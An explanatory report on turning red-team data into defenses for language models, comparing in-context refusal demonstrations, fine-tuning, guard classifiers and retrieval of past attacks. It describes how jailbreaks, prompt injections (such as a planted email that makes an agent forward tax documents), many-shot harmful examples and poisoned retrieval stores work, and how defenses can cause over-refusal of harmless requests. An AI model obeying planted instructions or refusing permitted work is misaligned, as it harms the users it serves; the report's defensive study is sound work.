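# In-context demonstrations, fine-tuning and classifiers as ways to use red-team data

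## What red-team data is and where a defense can put it

Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find out how it fails. Red teamers who work on large language models (the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) write prompts meant to make a model do something its developer trained it not to do, such as help with a crime or leak a user's password. The prompts that succeed, together with the bad answers they produce, are red-team data. Developers use this data to grade a model and to defend it.

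A developer can put a record in the model's prompt as an example of how to respond, in the model's training data, or in the training data of a separate program that screens traffic. The same attack can go in any of these places, but the resulting defenses differ in how they work, what resources they need and how an attacker gets around them.

### How people and programs find attacks

The early large collections of red-team data came from people. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, paid 324 crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. Each worker first wrote a short plan, then picked the more harmful of two possible replies after every turn, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The workers produced 38,961 attacks, but about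 80% came from some 50 of them, so the collection largely reflects the habits of a few dozen people. Anthropic used the choices between replies to train a preference model, a program that gives more harmful replies lower scores, and used the scores to build safer assistants.

Finding attacks by hand is slow. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found their first successful attacks manually but could not keep up, because the model's behavior varied from run to run and new versions kept arriving. The alternative is automated red teaming. In the usual arrangement, as described by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, an attacker model proposes a prompt, a target model answers, and a judge decides whether the answer is harmful. The attacker then uses that verdict to improve its next attempt.

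OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a more elaborate version, aimed at an agent that operates a web browser for its user. The attacker is a language model that learns by trial and reward. It can send a draft attack to a simulator, read how the agent would reason and act, and revise the draft several times before choosing a final attack. Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri's *AutoRISE* (2026) uses a coding agent to edit the program that generates the attacks instead of the individual prompts.

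Automation can produce a very large red-team dataset that contains few distinct ideas. For example, one of the Gemini team's methods takes attacks that already work and has a model rewrite them for new scenarios, which yields many thousands of variants.

### What one record holds

Red-team data has no standard format. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, merged twenty public datasets of attacks into one corpus of 444,498 distinct instructions, and found no standard set of attack categories among the public datasets they surveyed. Each entry in their corpus contains only the attack text and whatever labels the source supplied. Many of those attacks never worked. In two public competitions that supplied part of the corpus, only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective. A defender who wants to learn from the model's failures therefore also needs to know whether each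 attack succeeded.

Suppose a bookshop runs an assistant whose developer trained it never to reveal how a mystery novel ends. A customer asks it to play a character who has no reason to keep the secret, and the assistant names the murderer. The attack is the customer's whole message, including the role-play. The target behavior is revealing the ending of a mystery. The bad answer is the murderer's name. The corrected answer, which the assistant should have given, is a friendly refusal with an offer to describe the opening chapters.

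It helps to keep the target behavior separate from the disguise. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, call the plain request the seed prompt and its disguised version the attack prompt, and they send both to every system they test. If the bookshop's assistant names the murderer when a customer simply asks, the make-believe wasn't needed, and the developer has a more basic problem than disguised requests.

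The corrected answer is the only part of a record that isn't observed, so it has to be produced. For Gemini, Shi and colleagues reran successful attacks with an extra warning in the prompt and kept the responses in which the attack failed. A classifier then removed any response that still followed the attacker's instructions. They wanted answers close to what the model would have written anyway, since training on text unlike its own could damage its other abilities. Their records are also longer than the bookshop's, because Gemini was acting as an agent. Each one contains the system instructions and available functions, a conversation history, the user's request, the retrieved document with the attack inside it, and Gemini's response.

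### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The bookshop attack is a jailbreak, a prompt a user writes to get a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Much of the evidence about defenses concerns a different attack, prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the model reads to make it act against its user's request. In a hypothetical case from OpenAI, an attacker sends a user an email that tells the user's agent to forward tax documents to the attacker. When the user asks the agent to summarize unread mail, the agent reads the email and forwards the documents. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user.

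Researchers use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" differently. Shi and colleagues treat a jailbreak as one kind of "direct" prompt injection and call the planted kind "indirect". Damianakis and Psounis hold that neither category contains the other, because they define a jailbreak by its goal (forbidden content) and an injection by its mechanism (the attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or user). The narrow sense of prompt injection, planted material from a third party, is the most useful for comparing defenses, because its corrected answers differ from those for jailbreaks. A model should usually refuse a jailbreak, but with the poisoned inbox it should ignore the planted instruction and write the summary the user asked for. Refusing to touch the inbox would protect the tax documents but leave the user without the summary.

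The planted text may also look harmless. Forwarding an email is an ordinary request, and Shi and colleagues point out that even a model that handles harmful content flawlessly could follow such a request. A defense that detects jailbreaks by looking for dangerous subject matter may therefore miss the planted text.

### One record, three routes

Let f be the model, x a query and f(x) the model's answer. Let x₁ be the bookshop attack and y₁ the corrected answer to it.

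On the first route, the pair (x₁, y₁) becomes a demonstration, an example request and answer in the prompt for the model to imitate. With k demonstrations, the model receives the sequence [x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x] and answers the final x. Its weights, the numbers set by training, don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies it to safety with in-context defense (ICD), which places demonstrations of refused harmful requests before the user's message. The bookshop can do this even if it rents the model from another company and has no access to the weights. The change takes effect with the next customer, and deleting the demonstrations undoes it.

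The second route is fine-tuning, further training that changes the weights. With θ for the weights and n training pairs, a common loss is

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

where p is the probability the model gives to the corrected answer after reading the attack. The loss falls as the corrected answers become more likely, and training adjusts θ to bring it down. When the xᵢ are attacks, this is adversarial fine-tuning. Afterwards the developer could throw the record away, since its influence now lies spread across θ, where nobody can point to it or delete it. Only someone who holds the weights, or who buys access to a fine-tuning service, can take this route. It also takes longer, because the developer has to train a new version, check that nothing else broke and release it.

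The third way to use the record is to train a guard classifier, a separate model that blocks inputs or outputs it scores as harmful. The attack x₁ gets the label "harmful", and ordinary questions about books get the label "harmless". The guard learns to give each input a score s(x) between 0 and 1, and the system blocks x whenever s(x) is at or above a threshold τ. Training doesn't use the corrected answer, because a blocked customer gets a stock message. A guard that reads outputs can also learn from the bad answer. The operator can change the guard without changing f.

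| Route | What the record becomes | Where it is | Who can change it | How soon a change works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Attack and corrected answer, as text | The prompt | Anyone who writes the prompt | At the next request |
| Fine-tuning | Attack and corrected answer, as a training pair | The model's weights | Holders of the weights, or customers of a fine-tuning service | After training, testing and release |
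| Guard classifier | Attack or bad answer, with the label "harmful" | The guard's weights and threshold | The operator of the service | At once for the threshold; after retraining for the weights |

Real systems combine these routes. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) takes a handful of observed jailbreaks, has a language model write many variants of them ("jailbreak proliferation"), and gives the results to five defenses. One fine-tunes the guard, another puts the attacks most similar to the input in the guard's prompt so that it learns in context, and a third writes a suffix for the user's message. OpenAI used its attacks to train a new version of the browser agent, and says such findings also help it improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context. Even building the Gemini training set involved a warning in the prompt to produce the corrected answers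 and a classifier to filter them.

### Counting successes and false alarms

The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behavior. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it in a way that, with b for the target behavior, comes to

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), b)

where N is the number of attempts and c is a judge that returns 1 if the answer shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. When a guard stands in front of the model, an attempt counts as a success only if it fools the model and also gets past the guard.

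Suppose the bookshop tries 200 attacks on its assistant and 50 of them extract an ending. The ASR is 25%. The shop then adds a guard, which blocks 160 of the 200 attacks, including 45 of the 50 that had worked. Five still succeed, so the ASR falls to 2.5%. Next, the shop sends 1,000 ordinary questions. The guard blocks 10 of them, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it wrongly flags, is 1%. The assistant refuses another 20, perhaps because they resemble requests for an ending. Over-refusal counts both kinds of mistake, so it is 3%.

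Neither number means much alone, because raising τ lets through more attacks as well as more harmless questions. A guard that blocked everything would have an ASR of zero, and Maple and colleagues call a system that does nothing "vacuously safe". They also warn that a developer can train a model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak. The bookshop's assistant might then refuse all make-believe, including a child's request for a pirate story.

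The ASR also depends heavily on the judge, as well as on other testing choices, so the same ASR in two papers can describe quite different levels of danger. Maple and colleagues found that some studies count any answer without an explicit refusal as a success, some require a real attempt to respond, and others require an answer that fulfills the harmful purpose. If the assistant names the wrong murderer, the attack succeeds under the two looser rules and fails under the strict one. Mazeika and colleagues showed that changing the maximum length of the model's answer could shift the ASR by up to 30%. Prompt injection is easier to judge, since the agent either sent the private data or did not, but studies still differ in which attacks they count. Shi and colleagues report the rate for the single best attack each method found, whereas many jailbreak studies average over all the attacks they tried.

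### What the attacker knows

A static attack is one that the tester fixes in advance, without reference to the defense under test. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker develops against the defended system. A person or a program can write either kind. In their static tests, Shi and colleagues ran an automated search against an undefended Gemini, then replayed the resulting attacks with a defense switched on. In their adaptive tests, they left the defense on during the search. Nasr and colleagues also want the attacker to change strategy to counter the defense's design and to have plenty of computing power. They allow the attacker's access to range from full knowledge of the weights to seeing only the final text. They argue that people testing language models should assume, as computer security researchers long have, that the attacker knows how the system works.

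Testers also distinguish in-distribution attacks, which are of the kind the defense was given, from out-of-distribution attacks, which are different. The tester decides how different. Peng and colleagues use an unseen variant of each strategy that the defense has observed, which is a fairly small change. For Gemini, the change was in the tool used, since the training data included attacks through email but not through calendar events.

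An out-of-distribution test can still be static. If the bookshop has defended against the make-believe attack, the same make-believe about another novel is an in-distribution test. A new disguise from last year's list is out-of-distribution, but the test is static because the disguise's author never saw the defense. A customer who talks to the defended assistant, notices what it refuses and keeps rewriting until something works is an adaptive attacker, and no fixed list can replace testing against one.

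### Choosing a route

A developer who has found the bookshop attack needs to answer four questions before deciding what to do with it. How many recorded attacks does each defense need before it stops the next one of the same kind? Does it also stop other kinds of attacks, and people who adapt to it? How much does it reduce the model's ability, how many customers does it refuse, and how much computing does it use? And how much does a safety test's result depend on which defense was running? A model tested with demonstrations in its prompt is a different system from the same model tested behind a guard, even if both reports give the same model name.

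## Refusal demonstrations in the prompt

Adding refusal demonstrations to the prompt is the quickest of the three routes to try. Wei and colleagues proposed this method, called in-context defense (ICD), in 2023 and revised it in 2024. They found that including one or two refused requests in the prompt can make a model more likely to refuse the next request.

### The procedure

The developer first collects a few harmful requests. Wei and colleagues drew theirs at random from AdvBench, a public list of about 500 harmful instructions. An easy way to get a refusal for each request is to send it, undisguised, to a model with safety training and record the reply. Wei and colleagues used Vicuna, an open chat model. The developer then puts the k pairs of requests and refusals at the start of the conversation, before the user's message, as though they were earlier turns. The developer uses the same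 pairs for every user. A typical pair is a one-line request for weapon-making instructions and a two-sentence refusal containing an apology and a statement that this is illegal and dangerous.

The pairs go in the conversation rather than the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model), so a company that can't edit the system prompt can still use them.

None of these requests is a jailbreak. In the bookshop example, the demonstration would show a customer asking directly who the murderer is and the assistant politely declining, without the role-play that fooled the assistant. The original method therefore uses very little of what a red team finds. It keeps the target behavior, leaves out the role-play or other disguise, and pairs the direct request with a refusal that a safety-trained model already gives. A developer could instead use the successful jailbreak as the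 demonstration, with a corrected answer. The next section covers that option along with other questions of selection and placement.

It is a little odd that the original version works at all. The model already refuses the plain request, so the demonstration only shows what the model would do anyway, yet it has to change how the model responds to a disguised request.

### A mixture of two distributions

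Wei and colleagues explain the effect by treating the model's output as a blend of two probability distributions over text:

P = λP_H + (1−λ)P_S

Here P_H produces harmful answers, P_S produces safe ones, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the harmful part. Safety training pushes λ toward 0 but never all the way. In this model, the text so far is evidence about which part is producing the answer.

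The theory makes three assumptions. The first is that a request is equally likely under P_H and P_S, so only the answers help tell the two distributions apart. The second is that, within either distribution, earlier turns don't affect the answer to the current request. The third is that the distributions differ by a minimum amount Δ, meaning that for every harmful request, the careful writer's preferred refusal is more than e^Δ times as likely under P_S as under P_H.

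The rest is bookkeeping. Each refusal in the prompt multiplies the likelihood of P_H relative to P_S by at most e^(−Δ), so k refusals multiply it by at most e^(−kΔ). Score the harmfulness of an answer from 0 to 1. Wei and colleagues show that the defended model's expected harmfulness can exceed that of P_S alone by at most (2/(1−λ))·e^(−kΔ). To keep this excess below a tolerance ε, it is enough to have

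k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln 1/(1−λ) + ln 1/ε)

An attacker who wants the opposite effect fills the prompt with examples of harmful compliance. The same formula applies, with λ in place of 1−λ.

With λ = 0.01, ε = 0.01 and Δ = 2, the bracket for safe demonstrations is 0.69 + 0.01 + 4.61 = 5.31. Half of that is 2.65, so 3 demonstrations suffice. For harmful demonstrations the bracket is 0.69 + 4.61 + 4.61 = 9.90, so the attacker needs 5. Wei and colleagues connect this asymmetry with their experiments, where the defense used one or two demonstrations and the attack often needed ten or more.

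But the example also shows how loose the bound is. With λ = 0.01, the harmful part has a weight of only 1% before anyone adds a demonstration, so the excess harmfulness is already at most 0.01. The developer has therefore met the target with k = 0, and needs demonstrations only once something has raised λ.

A jailbreak might raise λ to 0.99, which would increase the number of safe demonstrations required to 5. If each refusal supplies exactly the minimum evidence, the weight on the harmful part falls from 99% to 93% after one demonstration, 64% after two, 20% after three, 3% after four and under 1% after five. Two demonstrations, the most that Wei and colleagues used, would leave most of the weight on the harmful part.

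### Where the assumptions strain

I set λ = 0.99 by hand there because the theory has no other place for a jailbreak.

The assumption about requests makes a user's message equally likely under P_H and P_S, so not even a devious message can shift the weight between them. A jailbreak might instead work by getting a harmful response from P_S itself. For example, the careful writer at the bookshop may not notice that the game of make-believe gives the ending away. More refusals wouldn't help in that case, because under the theorem they only bring the model's harmfulness down to the level of P_S, which is now high.

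The mixture idea also implies a weakness in any defense placed in the prompt. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023), the source of a very similar mixture model, includes a theorem about an operator who puts a fixed aligning text before the user's message. Under its assumptions, an attacker can still bring out the bad behavior, and the length of text the attacker needs grows only in proportion to the length of the operator's. The paper's experiment used Llama 2 13B, an open chat model, and tested agreeableness rather than harmful requests. The aligning prompt delayed the model's turn to the bad behavior by about one sentence. In Wei and colleagues' version, if safe and harmful demonstrations carry equal evidence, the attacker only has to outnumber the developer's demonstrations by a large enough margin.

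### The experiments

Wei and colleagues tested the defense on three open models of about 7 billion parameters (Vicuna, Llama 2 and QWen) and on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. All the harmful requests came from AdvBench, and each result is an average over three random draws of demonstrations.

Wei and colleagues used four attacks. GCG uses the model's gradients to search for a string of characters that, added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. In the transferred version, the attacker runs the search on other models and reuses the string on the target, which makes the attack static. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request over 20 rounds based on the target's replies. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to produce readable jailbreaks. For the adaptive tests, they ran GCG and AutoDAN for 100 steps each with the safe demonstrations already in the prompt. They don't class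 PAIR as adaptive, although it can adapt whenever the replies it uses come from the defended model.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | QWen | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred GCG | 60% → 4% | 21% → 0% | 35% → 21% | 1% → 0% |
| PAIR | 59% → 48% | 26% → 2% | 43% → 12% | 20% → 2% |
| GCG, adaptive | 95% → 75% | 38% → 20% | 63% → 24% | not run |
| AutoDAN, adaptive | 91% → 81% | 54% → 27% | 55% → 23% | not run |

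Each cell gives the ASR without a defense and then with two demonstrations. The most impressive result is the drop from 60% to 4% on Vicuna, but it comes from the attack with the least information about its target. When GCG could search against the defended models, the average ASR fell only from 65% to 40%, and Vicuna barely improved under PAIR. Two demonstrations still beat Self-Reminder, a rival defense that uses a written instruction to be safe, in nearly every test. Self-Reminder left Vicuna's ASR at 39% under transferred GCG. A later section covers subsequent tests with stronger adaptive attackers.

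Wei and colleagues also tested the defense against an attack that places examples of harmful compliance after the developer's refusals. On Vicuna, ten such examples raised the ASR from 1% to 87% without the defense. Two refusals placed before these examples lowered the ASR to 56%. The two refusals also lowered it from 45% to 36% against five harmful examples, and from 8% to 1% against one.

These numbers allow a rough check on the theory. If evidence simply added up, two refusals would cancel the same number of harmful examples however many the prompt contained. By linear interpolation between the undefended rates, they cancelled about one of the five harmful examples but nearly four of the ten. The refusals had an effect in the predicted direction, but its size does not fit simple addition.

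The defense seemed to do little harm to general performance or speed. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, two demonstrations moved Vicuna's score from 70.3 to 69.8 and GPT-4's from 88.1 to 89.4. On MT-Bench, which grades the helpfulness of answers out of 10, Vicuna went from 6.68 to 6.59 and GPT-4 from 8.89 to 9.24. Running time rose by 2% for Vicuna and by less than 1% for GPT-4. Wei and colleagues conclude that the defense avoids the false alarms that trouble filters, but neither benchmark is designed to measure over-refusal, so the scores can't show whether they are right. The section on costs returns to this question with story-writing requests that go wrong under this defense.

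### How far the results carry

The demonstrations and the test requests both came from AdvBench. Its requests are all similar, short, blunt orders to do something plainly harmful, so a refusal of one is a close guide to answering another. The results are weak evidence about harmful requests written in other styles, and they are no evidence about prompt injection, where refusing is usually the wrong response.

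Researchers usually score attacks on AdvBench by searching each answer for about thirty phrases typical of refusals and counting the attack as a success if none appears. The list includes "illegal" and "never", so the search would count a harmful answer that contained either word as a refusal. This method is especially risky for this defense, because the demonstrations teach the model to open with such phrases, and a model can apologize and then comply. Wei and colleagues knew the method was unreliable, so they also ran a judge model, and a person decided the cases where the two disagreed.

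Later work indicates how large the error can be. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured refusals and safety separately. Pangu-Embedded-7B, a Huawei model, refused 86.2% of plain AdvBench requests in its reasoning mode, but the judge rated only 75.0% of its answers safe. At least 11% of the answers were therefore classified as both refusals and unsafe.

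The same study is the best evidence on whether the defense still helps newer models. Wang and colleagues combined three refusal demonstrations with one of two system prompts. The role prompt describes the model as a safe, harmless assistant, and the task prompt describes its job as giving safe answers. Both include an instruction to refuse harmful requests. They tested the defense against six well-known jailbreak templates applied to all of AdvBench, so this was a static test.

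| Model | Role prompt alone | With three refusals | Task prompt alone | With three refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 5.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.5% | 2.3% | 7.3% | 7.2% |
| Qwen-7B | 5.4% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 9.2% | 22.4% | 22.6% | 38.5% |

With the role prompt, adding refusal demonstrations lowered the attack success rate for three of the five models but raised it for both versions of Qwen3-8B, the newest Qwen model tested. With the task prompt, the demonstrations raised it for almost every model. They had little to add because the written prompts had already prevented most of the successful attacks. The role prompt alone cut Qwen3-8B's attack success rate from 24.4% to 1.2%.

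Wang and colleagues explain the split by saying that refusals reinforce the model's assigned role but draw its attention away from a task instruction. That isn't very convincing, because both prompts are two sentences long and come first, so extra text should dilute them about equally. On Pangu, three harmless questions and answers about general knowledge lowered the ASR under the role prompt even further than the refusals did, to 0.8%, so the improvement there can't have depended on seeing refusals. Every test with demonstrations also had a system prompt, so the study doesn't measure Wei and colleagues' defense by itself, but it does show that adding refusals to a prompt isn't automatically safe.

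### Why examples change behavior

Two families of theory try to explain in-context learning in general, and they lead to different expectations about refusals.

The Bayesian account goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). Text is usually coherent, so a model that predicts it well has to infer what kind of document it is continuing. Given several examples, the model infers the hidden concept they share and continues accordingly. By Bayes' rule, the weight on a concept is proportional to its prior weight times the probability of the examples under that concept. Wei and colleagues' mixture is a version with only two concepts, harmful and safe.

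In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on real models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The training lowered the prior weight on harmful behavior, the counterpart of λ, but enough harmful examples in the prompt still brought the behavior back. This is consistent with safety training acting as a bias that enough examples can outweigh, but it doesn't prove it, because non-Bayesian curves fitted the data about as well, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge.

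How the evidence accumulates matters a good deal for the defense. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of a persona's yes-or-no answers and watched it take on the persona. Their formula for the log odds of the persona after N examples is

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the starting point, γ the strength of the evidence and α the rate at which repetition wears it out. Wei and colleagues' theory corresponds to α = 0. Suppose instead that α = 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration. In the example with λ = 0.99, the 5 demonstrations then become 25. Bigelow and colleagues also found that behavior changes slowly at first, then abruptly, then hardly at all. They could move the point of the jump by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, which in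 their theory changes b.

That study did not measure refusals, but its predictions extend to them fairly easily. A demonstration need not share a topic with the user's request, because it is evidence about the kind of conversation under way. Later refusals should add less than early ones. A second refusal might barely affect one attack but completely stop another, depending on how close each attack has brought the model to the point where its behavior changes suddenly.

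The rival account treats in-context learning as a kind of temporary fine-tuning. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, looked at attention, the operation by which a language model draws on earlier words when it processes the current one. With a simplification (they drop the step that makes the attention weights sum to 1), the output for the current word is

(W₀ + ΔW)q, with ΔWq = Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q)

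The vector q represents the current word, and W₀ stands for what the model would do without demonstrations. Each word i in the demonstrations has a vector vᵢ for the content it contributes and a vector kᵢ that determines how well it matches q. The sum has the same form as the change that a step of gradient descent, the standard training method, makes to a layer's weights, so the demonstrations act like a small weight update that disappears when the conversation ends.

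The effect of a demonstration on refusals depends on the product kᵢ·q, so a demonstration strongly affects the words it matches and weakly affects the rest. A demonstration in which a plain request is refused should therefore help most against attacks that still look like plain requests, and should fail against thoroughly disguised ones. This would favor retrieving demonstrations that resemble the incoming message.

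Wei and colleagues' results offer a rough test of the two accounts, because GCG leaves the harmful request intact and adds a string to it, whereas PAIR rewrites the request. On Vicuna, refusal demonstrations worked far better against transferred GCG than against PAIR, as matching would predict. On QWen they worked better against PAIR, cutting its success rate from 43% to 12%, compared with 35% to 21% for GCG, so the results don't favor either account.

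The evidence for the fine-tuning view is also weaker than the algebra suggests. Dai and colleagues compared the two kinds of learning on six classification tasks, using models of 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. In-context learning correctly classified more than 85% of the cases that fine-tuning had corrected. But it was often much more accurate overall (92.7% against 73.9% on one task), which is hard to reconcile with the two being the same process. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that in-context learning is sensitive to the order of the examples, while gradient descent on a batch ignores it. In their tests on LLaMA-7B, the two methods also changed the model's outputs differently. Shen and colleagues regard the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

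A newer version avoids the comparison with gradient descent. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that running a transformer block (one of the repeated units of these models) with some context gives the same result as running it without the context but with a small change to its weights. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result and leaves the study of models trained on language to future work. The equivalence is exact, but it holds for jailbreaks as well as refusal demonstrations, so it doesn't predict whether the model will refuse.

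Wei and colleagues' two-part mixture hides a further difficulty. If every demonstration is a refusal, the examples fit the concept "refuse everything" as well as they fit "refuse harmful requests", and only the model's prior favors the second reading. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) reports something similar for written safety prompts. The prompts shifted the internal representations of queries in a direction that made refusal more likely in general, but didn't clearly improve models' ability to recognize harmful queries. If demonstrations work the same way, they stop some attacks that the model never recognized, and the bookshop's assistant will turn away a few honest customers for the same reason.

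## Choosing, retrieving and placing the demonstrations

The original in-context defense uses refusals of plain requests as demonstrations. A developer could use successful jailbreaks instead, but a red team may have thousands, and only a few will fit in a prompt or help with any one request.

The choice matters because a demonstration of one jailbreak does little against another. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral). The attack was Skeleton Key, a template meant to persuade the model to relax its rules. It succeeded 53.4% of the time without a defense and 40.6% of the time when the demonstrations were refusals of plain requests. Refusals of a different jailbreak, ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside another task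 such as completing some code, worked no better than refusals of plain requests, with Skeleton Key succeeding 42.5% of the time.

### Looking up examples that resemble the message

Chen and colleagues propose Safety Context Retrieval (SCR), which keeps a large store of attacks paired with safe answers and searches it whenever a message arrives.

The developer starts by filling the store with plain harmful requests paired with refusals. Chen and colleagues took 50,000 of these pairs from WildJailbreak, a public dataset. When someone reports a new jailbreak, the developer applies it to a batch of harmful requests. The developer then gives the plain version of each request to a well-defended model and stores its refusal next to the disguised version. This is a convenient way to produce corrected answers because most models already refuse the plain version.

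When a new message arrives, an embedding model converts it into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. The system compares this vector with the vector of every stored attack and picks the closest few, usually four. The prompt then contains a short instruction to answer safely, followed by those attacks with their refusals, and finally the user's message.

Suppose the bookshop's red team has found that a game of make-believe gets the assistant to name the murderer in one novel. The developer adapts the game to forty other novels and stores each version with a polite refusal. When a customer tries the game on a new thriller, the search finds four of the stored versions, and the assistant reads them and their refusals before it reads the customer's message.

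For this to work, the search has to find the right kind of attack, and the examples it finds have to change the model's answer. Chen and colleagues tested the two steps separately. To test the search, they varied the size of the store from 500 to 50,000 entries, added a few examples of one attack, and checked whether the four closest entries belonged to that attack. With 8 to 16 examples of Skeleton Key or ReNeLLM in the store, accuracy was close to 100%. It was lower for an attack that translates requests into Marathi, which they attributed to other multilingual prompts already in the store.

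To measure the effect on answers, they used attack prompts from the benchmark that Peng and colleagues built for *Rapid Response*. They put 100 examples of each attack in the store and used 100 others for testing.

| Attack | Model | No defense | Fixed refusals (ICD) | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton Key | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% | 32.6% | 10.2% |
| Skeleton Key | Qwen2.5 7B | 42.9% | 48.0% | 32.6% |
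| Skeleton Key | Mistral 7B | 65.3% | 41.8% | 18.4% |
| ReNeLLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| ReNeLLM | Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0% | 34.0% | 15.0% |
| ReNeLLM | Mistral 7B | 75.0% | 22.0% | 14.0% |

Using two, three or four examples made little difference. Averaged over these two attacks and three models, the ASR was 55.9% without a defense, 18.5% with two retrieved examples, 17.6% with three and 16.2% with four. The individual results are noisier. Under Skeleton Key, Qwen2.5 had an ASR of 34.7% with two examples and 43.9% with three, which is no better than having no defense. With about 100 test prompts, each rate could easily be off by nearly ten points, so these results are weak evidence for ranking two, three and four examples.

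These are also fairly easy tests for a search engine. Both attacks reuse a template, so a stored prompt and a test prompt can share most of their words and differ mainly in the harmful request inside. In this report's terms, the tests are in-distribution and static. They show that a developer can stop many repeats of a known jailbreak without retraining. It would be a much harder test if an attacker rewrote the template to look different from the stored prompts.

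The store helped even when it held no examples of the attack's disguise. Against transferred GCG, SCR lowered the average ASR from 34.9% to 2.5%, compared with 9.9% for fixed refusals. Against PAIR, SCR lowered it only from 33.3% to 15.9%, compared with 21.5% for fixed refusals. The larger drop against GCG is consistent with the benefit coming from finding a refusal on the same topic, because GCG leaves the topic visible and PAIR rewrites the request. But some of the improvement may come from the written safety instruction that SCR also adds, which Chen and colleagues didn't test by itself.

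A retrieved example doesn't have to show a refusal. *RePD* (Wang, Liu and Xiao, 2024) searches a store of jailbreak templates for the one closest to the user's message, inserts a random question into it, and shows the model how to separate the question from the template. The model must then do the same with the user's message and state the question it finds before answering. The demonstration only teaches the model to find the question, and relies on its existing tendency to refuse harmful questions that are stated plainly. On Vicuna 7B the ASR was 26%, compared with 92% for Self-Reminder, the written safety instruction from the previous section. Using one model to extract the question and another to answer it lowered the ASR to 6%.

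### When nothing in the store matches

SCR's nearest-neighbor search always fetches the four closest entries, even if an attack resembles nothing in the store. At best, these are refusals on the right topic, which work somewhat better than fixed refusals. At worst, they have nothing to do with the message, for example when the attacker has encoded the request so that the embedding doesn't capture its meaning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method may struggle with highly novel attacks and ambiguous prompts.

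The best measurement of this problem comes from a guard rather than a model that answers users. The guard in Choi, Yang and colleagues' *MEMBRANE* (2026) looks up written descriptions of past attacks before deciding whether to block a message. The researchers built its memory from five kinds of attack and tested it on a sixth. They then let it learn from a stream of the new attack, scoring each message before the guard could learn from it.

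On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, FlipAttack (which scrambles the order of characters) got past the guard 15.0% of the time with the untrained memory and 0.7% with the updated one. Attacks that rely on ordinary persuasion were harder to stop, with their success rate falling from 46.6% to 27.0%. When the guard protected an agent that uses tools, the success rate of persuasion attacks fell from 73.9% to 34.5%, but the share of harmless tasks the guard refused rose from 5.1% to 17.0%.

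A memory can therefore adapt to a new attack, at least when someone labels the failures, but it doesn't protect against the first attacker to use it. Here another language model did the labeling, and every attack already had a harmless counterpart, though the researchers had to construct the ones for HarmBench themselves. A real service would have to find or write such counterparts as attacks arrived.

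### Poisoned stores

Users can change a defense that learns from them. An attacker might exploit this to make the model comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones.

To make a retrieval defense comply with harmful requests, an attacker needs to get an attack paired with a harmful answer into the store. The search would then add this pair to the prompt as a demonstration when someone sends a similar attack. SCR makes this difficult for an ordinary user, because a defended model writes the stored answers. It would be much easier for someone who can edit the store directly.

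Making the model refuse harmless requests takes less access. If the bookshop automatically stores whatever its staff or software reports as an attack, a prankster could get dozens of innocent pirate stories reported. When a child next asked for a pirate story, the assistant's prompt would contain four refusals of such stories. To catch this, somebody has to check the stored questions. Chen and colleagues recommend some human checking of stored answers, but a polite refusal would look safe to the checker.

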